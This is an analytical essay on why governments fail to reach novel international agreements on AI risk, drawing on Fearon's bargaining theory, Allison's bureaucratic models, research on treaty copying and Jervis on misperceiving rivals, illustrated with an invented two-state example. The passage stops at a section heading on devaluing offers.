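# Institutional barriers to new kinds of international agreement on AI risk

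## What counts as an institutional barrier to agreement

In international agreements on AI risk, governments accept duties or pool resources to reduce dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that no country can deal with alone. In their review *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) report that many researchers think the existing agreements fall short because they rest on voluntary commitments or broadly worded principles. Often the reason is that governments want different things. But why might two governments that fear the same outcome of AI development still fail to reach an agreement that would leave both better off than having none?

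The risks at issue cross borders. Scholefield and colleagues list misuse, such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, and malfunction, including cases where people lose control of an AI system. Experts disagree about how likely or how near the worst cases are. The review also gives other reasons for acting internationally. AI chips come from a global supply chain, so it takes several countries to check how developers use them, and competing governments may neglect safety.

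Some proposed agreements are for sharing information. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Others would limit what states or companies may do. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More ambitious limits would regulate any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation. The thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Joint projects go further, and one draft treaty in the same review would send models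 above 10²³ operations to a shared safety laboratory and ban all models above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

Washington and Beijing are not necessarily missing a stronger agreement that both want. Trump said in September that he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." If that is the considered interest of the United States, there may be no stronger agreement for a barrier to block. So we need to explain when a good agreement exists before asking what stops governments from reaching one.

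### Fearon's bargaining account

The standard account comes from the political scientist James Fearon's work on war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) points out that war destroys lives and wealth, so two states that could foresee the result should both prefer to agree on it beforehand and avoid the losses. He asks why they fight instead.

A dispute between two states can be represented as a scale from 0 to 1, where state A wants 1 and state B wants 0. If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and the winner takes everything. Fighting also loses A an amount *c* and B an amount *d*, whoever wins. If neither state seeks or avoids risk, war is worth *p* − *c* to A and 1 − *p* − *d* to B. A settlement at point *x* gives A *x* and B 1 − *x*, so A prefers it to war if *x* is above *p* − *c*, and B prefers it if *x* is below *p* + *d*. Both states prefer any settlement between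 those two values to war, and this range exists because fighting would lose them a combined *c* + *d*, which is also its width.

In Fearon's example, two players are dividing $100. Either can pay $20 to start a fight that each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth $30 on average to each. Any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting. These splits make up the bargaining range, the set of agreements that every party prefers to no agreement.

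The alternative to an agreement on AI is usually continued competition rather than war. Fearon's proof that the bargaining range is never empty assumes that war only destroys value and that states can divide the stakes as finely as they like. Competition in AI, by contrast, also produces things governments want, and a state well ahead may expect to gain from it. The bargaining range on AI may therefore be empty, so each case has to be checked.

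When the range does exist, Fearon thinks rational states fail to agree on a split within it for two main reasons. One is private information. If each player in the $100 game feels sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split can satisfy both. Talking does not reliably solve this, because each side has a motive to exaggerate its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how well their army could fight. The Russians had no reason to believe them if they said so, and explaining the war plan to prove it would have ruined the plan.

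The other reason is a commitment problem: a state cannot assure others that it will keep a promise once it would gain by breaking it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If whoever strikes first in the $100 game wins four times in five, a surprise attack is worth $60 to either player, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. Both would still prefer many of the possible splits to an open fight, but neither can trust the other to honour one. A slower version of the problem arises when one state is growing stronger. It cannot credibly promise not to demand more later, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

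Both problems also apply to AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts signalling models from Fearon's later work to a state that gains a decisive strategic advantage, here meaning a lead in AI large enough to let it override a rival's sovereignty. The leader may not want to use its lead that way, but only the leader knows this, and a frightened rival might attack first to prevent the lead.

Such fears feed a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Fearon argues that explanations of this kind are incomplete because they don't show why two states that fear each other cannot strike a bargain that would reassure them both. Verification, or checking that other parties are keeping an agreement, is part of the usual solution. It replaces some private information with evidence and lets a state respond to cheating before the cheater benefits.

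### Inside the government

An institutional barrier is a feature of how governments process, judge or generate proposals that blocks an agreement each side would prefer to having none. Fearon's analysis leaves out such barriers because he deliberately treats each state as a single rational actor. In a footnote, he sets aside causes that lie inside states, though he calls them "very important empirically".

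Here, a government "prefers" an agreement if it would choose it after examining it with the evidence it could get and allowing for the chance that the other side cheats.

There are three such barriers to consider:

- **Bureaucratic routines** keep a proposal from reaching the people who could accept it, or change it on the way until it is no longer worth accepting.
- **Settled assumptions about rivalry** lead officials to misjudge a proposal that does reach them, because they take the rival's hostility, or the existence of a race, as given.
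- **Failure of imagination** is the absence of a feasible option from the set decision-makers consider, as distinct from its rejection.

All three should weigh most heavily on proposals for novel arrangements. A novel arrangement is an agreement whose form has no close precedent among the states asked to join it, whatever its subject. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) separate proposals for new bodies modelled on old ones, such as an AI panel that copies the UN's climate panel, from proposals for institutions that have no adequate model. Their review concentrates on the first kind. They also warn that strong trends now push states towards extending or adapting what already exists.

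Preferring a familiar form of agreement can be reasonable, because its past failures and drawbacks are on record. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists precedent among the properties that make states trust a condition for relaxing an agreement, but ranks it last, below accuracy, the preservation of sovereignty and verifiability. Finke bases this ranking on the assumption that the signatories take AI risk about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s.

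### An illustrative example

In this invented case, two states, Norland and Sudland, are deciding what to do about a danger from AI that worries both. The numbers measure how good each outcome would be for each state, with the risk of cheating already counted.

| Outcome | Norland | Sudland |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 40 | 40 |
| Inspection treaty copied from an older one | 45 | 35 |
| Unfamiliar package | 55 | 50 |

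Sudland is right to refuse the inspection treaty, which is worth 35 to it, compared with 40 under no agreement. Norland could not fix this by paying Sudland to sign. Fearon points out that side payments can often rescue a lopsided deal, but this treaty is worth 80 in total, the same as no agreement, so compensating Sudland would use up Norland's entire gain.

Suppose the package, worth 105, combines a jointly run testing laboratory with a guaranteed quota of Norland's computing time for Sudland. Both states would prefer it to either alternative, but nobody drafts it, so they end up with 40 each.

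Routine could produce this result without anyone opposing the package. Norland's foreign ministry passes the matter to its arms control bureau, whose standard operating procedure (a fixed routine for handling a class of cases) begins with the text of the last inspection treaty. If an official elsewhere suggests the package anyway, it must go through clearance, in which several departments must approve a position before a government adopts it. The trade ministry strikes out the computing quota because it is responsible for quotas and has no rule for this one. The security service strikes out the laboratory. Each objection is defensible given the objector's role, but together they leave only inspections, which Sudland has already refused.

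Now suppose the package reaches Sudland's cabinet intact, and is worth 52 to Sudland if Norland keeps its word and 12 if Norland cheats. If anyone had gathered the evidence, it would have put the chance of cheating at 5 per cent, which gives the package its value of 50. But Sudland's analysts have long assumed that Norland cheats when it can, so they put the chance at 35 per cent. The package now looks worth 38, and the cabinet rejects it, though it would have accepted at any estimate below 30 per cent. If the evidence had supported 35 per cent, the refusal would have been sound and the trouble would have been an ordinary commitment problem. There is an institutional barrier here only because the analysts relied on an assumption that nobody checked. The same thing can happen when officials mistake a trust dilemma, where each side would cooperate if it expected the other to, for a prisoner's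 dilemma, where cheating always pays.

Or perhaps nobody thinks of the package, so both cabinets compare the inspection treaty only with no agreement, and reason correctly about those two options. This version is the hardest to detect, because an observer who sees Sudland reject the only proposed text will conclude that the two states' interests conflict, and they do conflict over that text. How to distinguish this situation in practice from one where no agreement would benefit both states is a separate problem.

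Fearon mentions a similar real dispute, the quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. He writes that it "doubtless occurred to no one" to let the candidates alternate year by year, but adds that alternating kings would have broken so many conventions as to be unworkable at home. Under the definition used here, an option that could not have worked is not a missed opportunity, however original it is, so anyone who alleges a failure of imagination has to show that the missing option was feasible.

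### Hard cases

If a government refuses a treaty because nobody can verify it, the barrier is not, on its face, institutional. Once the government allows for undetected cheating, the treaty is worth less to it than no agreement, and Fearon's account fully explains the refusal. Better detection alone might not solve the problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an agreement between two blocs racing to build advanced AI, in which stability depends on how much the first side to defect improves its chance of winning. A state that is monitored but not otherwise constrained may still break away suddenly.

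If engineers knew of a workable way to verify the treaty but never got to comment on the draft, the barrier was institutional, because the government's way of handling proposals kept it from learning that the treaty was verifiable. The intermediate case is harder to classify. No method exists yet, but a modest research programme would probably produce one. The treaty is not feasible at that point, but a joint research programme is, and leaving that programme off the list of options could count as a failure of imagination.

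A treaty that a legislature will not ratify is harder to classify, because the definition refers to what "each side" prefers and a divided state has no single preference. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Suppose 60 of 100 senators favour an AI treaty and 40 think it bad for the country. This seems better described as a conflict of interest inside the state than as an institutional barrier, even though the two-thirds rule is a feature of how the government processes proposals. The 40 senators have used their constitutional say to oppose the treaty on its merits, and the way forward is to persuade them or change the terms. The case is different if the treaty has the votes but fails because no committee will take charge of it, or if the negotiators drafted a treaty out of habit when a nonbinding text would have served. Maas and Villalobos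 note that US policy has been shifting towards nonbinding agreements, so choosing one would not be unusual.

An old form applied to a new subject does not count as novel here. An inspection treaty for AI data centres that was closely modelled on nuclear inspections would therefore not be novel, even though no inspection treaty has covered data centres. The US-China incident channel is not novel either, because rival governments have run crisis lines since Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963. Forms also lose their novelty with time. The control that states granted to International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors had no precedent when they accepted it, as Finke points out, but negotiators now use it as their model. Agreements with familiar forms can still face institutional barriers. An incident channel, for example, can fail because no office on one side has the authority to answer a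 message, even when both presidents want it to work.

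## Bureaucratic routines and the reuse of old institutions

The political scientist Graham Allison studied the gap between what leaders want and what their governments do, using the Cuban missile crisis as his case. He published the study as an article in 1969 and as a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) call it a landmark in research on bureaucracy and foreign policy, but devote most of the paper to its flaws.

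In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union removed the missiles. Most explanations of the crisis treated each government as a single person who lists the options, works out their consequences and picks the best, which is also how Fearon treats states. Allison proposed two other models to use alongside this one.

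### Allison's two models

In the organisational-process model, a government is a loose alliance of large organisations. Leaders divide a problem among them because nobody could handle all of it, and each organisation deals with its part using its existing standard operating procedures. Allison calls a rehearsed set of these procedures a program, such as one for fighting an enemy unit or answering an embassy's cable. Leaders can choose which programs to run and in what combination, but they cannot easily get one that nobody has rehearsed. When no program fits, the organisation looks for an answer close to the symptom, and then close to what it is already doing. The best forecast of its behaviour is therefore a small variation on what it did before.

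Allison's best evidence is the air strike that Kennedy considered but did not order. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first wanted a "surgical" strike that would destroy the missiles and little else. When they asked the Air Force for details, its planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba and proposed bombing missile sites, storage depots, airports and the artillery facing the US naval base at Guantánamo. US manuals also classed the missiles as mobile, so some might have moved before the bombers arrived, and the commander would promise no more than 90 per cent success. The following week, after Kennedy had chosen the blockade, a closer look showed that moving and reassembling the missiles took six days.

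The Navy had its own plan for the blockade. Kennedy is said to have ordered the Navy to draw the blockade line closer to Cuba, to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, more time to think. Allison inferred from where sailors first boarded a ship that the line had not moved, though he admitted his reconstruction was partly speculative. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked what the Navy would do if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions, its top admiral waved the manual of regulations at him and shouted that it was all in there.

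In the governmental-politics model, the players are individual officials, each of whom sees a different side of an issue and will take the blame for a different kind of failure. They bargain through "action-channels", Allison's term for the regular routes by which a government acts on a type of issue. These routes largely determine who takes part and when. The result may be something that no player wanted. In Allison's account, the blockade won because McNamara, Robert Kennedy and the president's counsel Theodore Sorensen united behind it, because the president was uneasy about the people who favoured an air strike, and because nobody checked the Air Force's estimate. He thought that if any one of these had been missing, the air strike might have gone ahead.

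Both models help explain a delay just before the crisis. On 4 October an interdepartmental committee decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles did not take place until 14 October. In between, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Air Force argued over whose pilots should fly. They ended up training Air Force pilots to fly the CIA's planes.

### A proposal on its way through a government

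Suppose Norland's foreign ministry has received a draft of the package that would have suited both Norland and Sudland, with its joint testing laboratory and computing quota for Sudland.

Some office has to take responsibility for an agreement on AI risk, but the package involves arms control, trade, science and intelligence, and no office handles all four. Departments will fight over the work if it brings money and staff, as the CIA and the Air Force did over the U-2, and will try to pass it to one another if it brings only trouble. The ministry could set up a new office for the purpose, but Drezner (2000), in *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*, argues that "missionary" institutions, meaning agencies built around an idea, face a trade-off between surviving and thriving. An office that stands apart from the rest of the government can keep the idea alive more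 easily, but the departments whose help it needs can also ignore it more easily.

Suppose the arms control bureau wins. Its officials are used to inspection treaties, so they ask what there is to count, how often inspectors may visit and who settles disputes. These questions suit the laboratory fairly well but not the computing quota, which is what made the deal worth having for Sudland. An official therefore labels the quota a confidence-building measure and moves it to an annex. The summary for the minister then describes an ordinary inspection treaty with an odd extra attached.

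Then comes clearance, where each department looks at its own part.

| Department | What the package asks of it | What it stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Reserve computing time for a rival | Control over export licences, and the goodwill of local firms that want the same chips |
| Security service | Let Sudland's scientists into a laboratory | Secrets, and its reputation if any leak |
| Defence | Submit some of its own AI models for testing | The freedom to develop them unobserved |
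| Finance | Fund the laboratory for ten years | Money for other commitments |
| Science | Lend its best testers | Staff for its own research |

The package can fail without any department vetoing it, because each department can reduce its value to Sudland and nobody is responsible for tracking how much is left. The package starts out worth 50 to Sudland, compared with 40 for no agreement. The trade ministry makes the quota subject to renewal every year, which lowers the package's value to Sudland by 4. The security service lets Sudland's scientists see test results but not the models, which lowers it by another 4. The finance ministry will promise money for only three years, which lowers it by 3 more. Sudland would have accepted the package after any two of these changes, but after all three it is worth only 39, and Sudland refuses.

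If the departments do have vetoes, small doubts in each one can combine to block a sound package. If each of the five has a 90 per cent chance of approving the package, independently of the others, all five will approve it only 59 per cent of the time.

The difficulty would continue after the agreement was signed. Allison expected that projects would rarely turn out as designed if they required existing units to do tasks they had never rehearsed. If Norland's inspectors ran the joint laboratory, they might well run it as an inspection site.

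### What the critics leave standing

The most obvious reply is that a president can tell the departments what to do. In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), Krasner calls Allison's picture misleading because it hides this power, and dangerous because it relieves high officials of the responsibility that democratic politics depends on. The president appoints the heads of departments, can dismiss them, and decides whose advice to hear. Robert Kennedy, for example, had a role in the missile crisis because his brother, the president, wanted him there, not because his post entitled him to one.

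Krasner also points out that officials often do not take the position one would expect from their office. In 1962 the Secretary of Defense was among the least warlike of Kennedy's advisers. In the 1966 and 1967 arguments over Vietnam, the Secretary of Defense pressed for diplomacy while the Secretary of State defended the military. President Nixon's then-recent opening to China is also hard to explain if governments only ever adjust what they did before.

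In the Cuban case, Krasner attributes only five days of the ten-day delay before the U-2 flight to the quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force, and the rest to an engine failure and bad weather. The Air Force's mistake about the missiles may not have changed the outcome either. Robert Kennedy had moral objections to a surprise attack, and the president had learned to distrust military estimates and could still order a strike if the blockade failed. Krasner thinks the most important decision was to rule out doing nothing or relying on diplomacy, and that it came from the president's values.

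But Krasner concedes that some options never reach the president, and that the president deals with others only cursorily, without going beyond what the bureaucracy offers. He says this happens when the president is not paying attention. He also allows that a leader short of time may have to take the options on offer, and he finds Allison more convincing on how governments carry out decisions than on how they make them.

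Bendor and Hammond criticise Allison's logic. They argue that his assumptions are often unclear, that many of his hypotheses do not follow from them, and that several key propositions in his organisational-process model are incorrect. They also think he misread parts of the research he drew on. They find his governmental-politics model too complex in some ways and his model of the single rational actor much too simple, because it assumes complete information. In Fearon's model, states are rational but still fail to agree because each lacks information about the other. Evidence that Allison's models do better than one with a fully informed rational actor therefore does not show that they do better than Fearon's.

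Bendor and Hammond classify models by whether there is one decision-maker or many, whether the many share goals, whether they are perfectly rational, and whether they have complete information. This gives twelve types. Allison's two alternatives overlap, since both can describe many imperfectly rational people with conflicting goals and incomplete information. Whether goals are shared affects which remedy would work. If Norland's departments all wanted the package but did not know about one another's changes, a running total of Sudland's remaining gain might have saved it. If the trade ministry wanted the package to fail, the total would have made no difference, and someone would have had to overrule the ministry.

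Allison and Philip Zelikow revised *Essence of Decision* in 1999, using newly released records. Bernstein judged in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition still did not explain the crisis and left some conceptual problems unresolved.

Allison's models support the claim that routine has most influence over proposals that no leader is following closely, over the options available when time is short, and over what happens after a decision. They do not support the broader claims that routine overpowers a determined leader or that an official's post reliably predicts that official's view. The missile crisis was a hard test of the narrower claim because Kennedy gave the crisis nearly all his time for two weeks. By contrast, an unfamiliar proposal about AI will usually spend months among officials before any president hears of it. But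 the clearance process should not be blamed when a president has studied a proposal and turned it down.

### Use, select, change, create

Habit also shapes how governments negotiate. In *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, Jupille, Mattli and Snidal examine how states respond when a new problem calls for cooperation and international institutions already exist. They assume that states are boundedly rational, with limited knowledge and attention, and so start from what exists, consider options progressively further from it, and stop at the first that is good enough. A perfectly rational state would instead compare where every possible path ends and work backwards to the best first step.

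| Step | When states take it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | One institution is the obvious place to go, and it gives acceptable results | A new virus goes to the World Health Organization |
| Select | Several existing institutions could handle the problem | A North American trade dispute could go to the regional trade agreement or to the World Trade Organization |
| Change | No institution fits, but one would fit if its basic rules were different | European Union members revise their treaties |
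| Create | No institution fits, even after revision | Governments found NATO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in the 1940s |

Jupille and colleagues expect using an existing institution to be the most common choice, and creating a new one to be rare, difficult and slow. Each step from use to creation takes more resources and carries more risk than the one before. In *The Choice of International Institutions*, Jupille and Snidal (2006) say that states change institutions or create new ones only when no suitable venue exists. The boundaries between the steps are blurred, because every new institution inherits something from older ones.

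If governments were asked to share the results of tests for dangerous abilities in AI models, including unreleased models, the United States and China might first try to use their new incident channel. If exchanging a few summaries a year satisfied both governments, they would not look for another way to share results.

The channel might be too narrow, since it is for emergencies and has only two members. The next step would be to choose a body that already works on AI, such as the G20 group of large economies, the United Nations (UN) or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. Governments would care which one was chosen, because the choice would partly determine who takes part. China belongs to the G20 and the UN but not to the OECD.

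If none of these bodies could keep secret test results safe or oblige anyone to hand them over, members could change one of them by writing these duties into its founding rules. Setting up a working group under the existing rules would not count as changing the body, because Jupille and colleagues treat minor adjustments as a form of use. Governments would create a new body only if this failed too. Even the new body might copy an old one, as it would under proposals for an atomic energy agency for AI.

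The good-enough rule can stop the search too early. Suppose Norland will accept any option worth at least 45. Its existing channel with Sudland would give it 43, an existing forum 46, a revised forum 49 and the unfamiliar package 55. If Norland compared all four, it would pick the package. But it considers them in that order and stops at the existing forum, so it never works out what the package is worth.

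This isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose that pursuing the package would take time and political effort worth 5 to Norland, with a 60 per cent chance of success and the existing forum to fall back on. The attempt is then worth 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 46 − 5, or 46.4, slightly more than the 46 from stopping. With a 50 per cent chance it is worth 45.5, and Norland does better to stop. There is an institutional barrier only if the missed agreement would still have been better after counting the time and effort needed to pursue it.

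Jupille, Mattli and Snidal (2013) also argue that limited rationality can prevent agreement even when the joint gain is large and there is little to quarrel about, because nobody finds the gain. Standard theory expects agreement to be easy in such cases. But limited rationality can also help, since states that cannot foresee who will benefit most may bargain less hard. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of their book, they report that where governments did not know how severe the later effects on each side would be, they agreed quickly and fought over revisions afterwards. The same might happen with AI, since no government knows who will be ahead in ten years, though a state confident of its lead has less reason to be relaxed about the terms.

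Their cases come from commerce, and one shows that a new institution can be slow to create but achieve a lot. By the mid-nineteenth century, merchants were calling for a system to settle international trade disputes in Egypt. The Mixed Courts opened in 1876, after long negotiations among the leading trading nations. By the mid-1920s they were deciding nearly 24,000 cases a year, and they lasted until 1949.

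Jupille and colleagues presume that states have reasons to cooperate and ask only what form the cooperation takes, which is an important limit of their theory. A government that keeps using a weak institution may be following the sequence in the theory, or it may prefer the institution because it is weak.

### How much do treaties copy?

If states prefer what they already have, their new treaties should resemble earlier ones. In *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?* (2015), Allee and Elsig describe a trade agreement between Canada and Peru whose annexes contain a "Schedule of Colombia". Canada was negotiating with Colombia at about the same time, and someone apparently pasted in the wrong text.

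To find out how common copying is, Allee and Elsig collected 211 English-language preferential trade agreements dated from 1954 to 2009. In each, two parties gave each other better access to their markets than they gave outsiders. Software compared every agreement with those signed earlier or in the same year, and counted any run of five or more identical words as a match. Allee and Elsig then recorded the share of each agreement's text that also appeared in its closest match. The average was 58 per cent and the median 69 per cent. Two agreements, both signed by Albania in 2003, reached 99 per cent. Counting only whole matching sentences lowered the average overlap in a test sample by about ten percentage points.

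The published version of the study covers several hundred agreements. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?*, at least 100 of them each take 80 per cent or more of their contents from a single earlier treaty.

Kim's working paper *The Language of Institutional Design* (2015) seems to find the opposite. Kim compared English-language trade agreements from 1960 to 2013, giving the number as 317 in one place and 416 in another. She counted runs of four or more identical words, a looser test than Allee and Elsig's, and found an average overlap of about 3.2 per cent and a median of about 0.25 per cent. She concludes that countries may often tailor agreements to their partners.

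Allee and Elsig look at each agreement's closest match, whereas Kim averages over all pairs, including pairs of unrelated agreements. Heavy copying within small groups could therefore produce both sets of results. For example, 300 agreements might fall into 30 families of ten, with members of a family sharing 80 per cent of their text and agreements from different families sharing none. Every agreement except the first in each family would have an 80 per cent match among its predecessors, so the average closest match would be 72 per cent. But only 1,350 of the 44,850 possible pairs would lie within a family, so the average over all pairs would be 2.4 per cent and the median would be zero.

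The samples also differ. Allee and Elsig left out most annexes and the longest agreements, while Kim included annexes and protocols. Kim suggests that annexes account for much of the variety because they often contain reservations and exceptions. Allee and Elsig, by contrast, expected that including lists of products would have raised their figures, because the lists use standard descriptions. Running both measures on the same texts, with and without annexes, would show how much each choice matters.

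It is less clear why states copy. Allee and Elsig found that the states that copied most nearly always reused their own earlier treaties, which could reflect convenience or one side's insistence on its usual terms. Their abstract suggests that governments with little capacity rely on templates, while powerful states copy to spread their own rules. Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal tested such explanations in *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements*, which covers labour and environmental clauses in 348 agreements from 1989 to 2009. They linked agreements that shared wording and modelled how the network grew. They found that efficiency explained the pattern and that the power of rich states had no systematic effect. However, these clauses are often vague and only loosely related to trade, so states may not have cared enough to fight over them.

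All this is indirect evidence about agreements on AI or any other security matter. There are hundreds of trade agreements, and the same ministries negotiate them repeatedly with friendly partners. Security agreements between rivals are few, and a badly chosen clause in one can do far more harm. Copying words is also different from copying arrangements. Peacock and colleagues distinguish boilerplate, which repeats exact wording, from templates, which repeat only the general content. A treaty could use standard wording throughout and still set up something new, or describe an old inspection system in new language. Researchers can also compare only treaties that exist, so their figures cannot show that copying ever prevented a better agreement.

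### Similar AI policies in different bodies

There is some evidence from AI policy itself. In *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026), Turbov reports on a University of Cambridge project that analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies over a decade. The bodies include the UN, the OECD, NATO, the African Union, the G20, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The researchers found that the bodies had similar priorities, including accountability for algorithms, data protection, help for workers and security cooperation, although they had expected them to divide along geopolitical lines.

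The methods differ. On transparency, for example, APEC stresses human officials who authorise the use of AI and keep the final say, and ASEAN wants people to know when an AI system affects a decision about them. The African Union asks for explanations that make sense in local terms, while the G20 relies on shared principles that each member can apply in its own way. Turbov sees these as different ways of reaching the same result and attributes the agreement on priorities to shared problems rather than coordinated negotiation.

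Copying could also explain some of the similarity. Turbov himself notes that the OECD's AI principles were non-binding when they appeared in 2019 and that by 2024 they had become a baseline that the G20 endorsed and national strategies cited. Many governments also sit in several of these bodies and can take a draft from one to another. If shared problems were the only cause, we would expect similar aims to appear in bodies that had little contact, in different words and at about the time each problem arose. If governments copied, we would expect the same phrases, and perhaps the same omissions, in successive documents from bodies with common members. The differences in method are evidence against wholesale copying, but the spread of the OECD's principles suggests that the bodies did not work entirely independently. Turbov's article does not give the dates and wording needed to tell how much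 each cause contributed. Both probably played a part, since governments are more likely to borrow a list of priorities when they recognise the problems on it.

Almost any government can favour accountability. Even if the convergence is genuine, it does not show whether the United States or China would accept a limit on its most capable models or let the other side check compliance.

### The case for routine

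Governments need routines. Krasner points out that large organisations could hardly function if they treated every problem as unique, and Allison says that where procedures suit the work, average results are better than if officials handled each case from scratch. An agreement on AI would also depend on procedures. If inspectors had to check hundreds of data centres the same way each year, both sides would want them to follow a manual.

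Peacock and colleagues note that standard clauses take less time to draft and negotiate, and that states can learn from experience how others will interpret them. A government can also reuse a clause that its own laws already satisfy. Small states with few lawyers gain the most from reuse, though they may end up with a clause that suits other states better.

Clearance screens out bad ideas, including most of those that only look original. Suppose that 100 unfamiliar proposals reach a government and 10 of them are good. Adopting a good one brings 10 units of benefit, and adopting a bad one does 5 units of harm. If clearance stops nine in ten of the bad proposals and four in ten of the good ones, nine bad and six good proposals get through, for a net gain of 15. Adopting everything would produce a net loss of 350. A process that rejects four in ten good ideas can therefore be well worth having,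 and anyone who wants to weaken it should say how many bad ideas would also get through. It might be better to leave the process alone and give some rejected proposals a second look.

Routines work worst in important cases that don't resemble earlier ones, and organisations are slow to recognise such cases. Allison thought dramatic change was more likely when budgets were unusually generous, after long periods of scarcity, or after an undeniable failure, and that it mostly followed major disasters. Jupille and colleagues likewise expect new institutions mainly after a breakdown or a major crisis. An agreement meant to prevent a first AI catastrophe would come too late if it followed this pattern, unless a leader took an interest sooner.

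## The assumption that a rival is hostile

Officials who receive a proposal from a rival must judge the rival's intentions as well as the text. Sudland's cabinet turned down a good agreement because its analysts overestimated the chance that Norland would cheat. Even careful analysts can make this mistake, because a belief about a rival can persist despite a lot of contrary evidence, partly for good reasons.

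### How a belief outlasts the evidence

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that fitting new information to existing beliefs is not necessarily irrational. He cites experiments in which people took longer to recognise trick playing cards, such as a black heart, than normal ones, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards. Since nearly all cards are normal, expecting a normal card usually gives the right answer. Similarly, an official who has watched a rival cheat for ten years can reasonably doubt its first friendly gesture.

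Assuming that a rival is hostile becomes a problem when no number of friendly gestures would change the assumption. Suppose that a state with limited aims behaves well two times in three, and an aggressor one time in three. Analysts who start 90 per cent sure that a rival is an aggressor then watch it behave well five times and badly twice. Each good act should halve the odds that it is an aggressor and each bad act should double them, so the analysts should end up only 53 per cent sure. If they count the bad acts but explain away the good ones, they will end up 97 per cent sure.

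People do seem to explain away good acts. *Hawkish Biases* (2009), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon, describes how people usually give too much weight to character and too little to circumstances when they explain someone else's behaviour. In one early experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and took them as evidence of the writers' own views, even when they knew that the writers had not chosen which side to argue. But when someone they distrust behaves well, people credit the circumstances instead. Daniel Heradstveit found the same pattern in interviews with political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria.

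*The belief system and national images* (Holsti, 1962) is a study of one official, John Foster Dulles, US Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959. It starts from the premise that decision-makers act on their images of other states, accurate or not. Holsti coded Dulles's public statements for how hostile Dulles thought Soviet policy was, how strong and successful he thought the Soviet Union was, and how good or bad he judged it overall. When Dulles saw less hostility, he also tended to see more weakness and failure, while his overall judgement hardly changed. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, for example, Dulles attributed the cut to economic need and suggested that the men might go on to make more dangerous weapons.

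Dulles may have been right about the Soviet economy, and a Secretary of State also has reasons to sound tougher in public than he feels. His view was also not completely fixed. According to Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, he and President Eisenhower came to see the Soviet Union differently in 1956, three years after Stalin's death.

### The spiral and deterrence models

Jervis set out the two main theories of how misjudging a rival leads to war in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe but are caught in a security dilemma. Each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression, and each round of arming or threats seems to confirm the fears that led to the last one, so firmness makes a frightened rival more dangerous. In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor looking for weakness.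 Each concession leads it to expect more, until it demands something the other side will fight for.

Teaching notes on MIT OpenCourseWare call the two models "similar in kind and opposite in substance". In both, a state adopts a policy because it wrongly expects the rival to comply, but the policy that would work in one model makes things worse in the other. A government therefore needs to know which kind of rival it faces, and the rival's behaviour may not show this.

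| What happens | Reading under the spiral model | Reading under the deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| The rival arms after a show of firmness | The firmness frightened it | The firmness did not go far enough |
| The rival backs down after a show of firmness | It never wanted a fight | Firmness worked |
| The rival offers a concession unasked | It wants to reduce tension | It is weak, so pressure will bring more |
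| The rival rejects a concession | It doubted that the offer was sincere | The offer made it bolder |

In October 2025 China sharply tightened its export controls on rare earths, minerals that many industries need and that are mostly processed in China. *Surveying the Experts*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes some of China's moves in this period as retaliation in kind against the Trump administration and others as attempts to gain an advantage in negotiations. Americans can easily put the rare earth controls in whichever category fits the view of China they already hold.

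The models are also hard to test against history. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never specified what a spiral consists of, and that research on spirals suffered as a result.

### Devaluing an offer because of who made it

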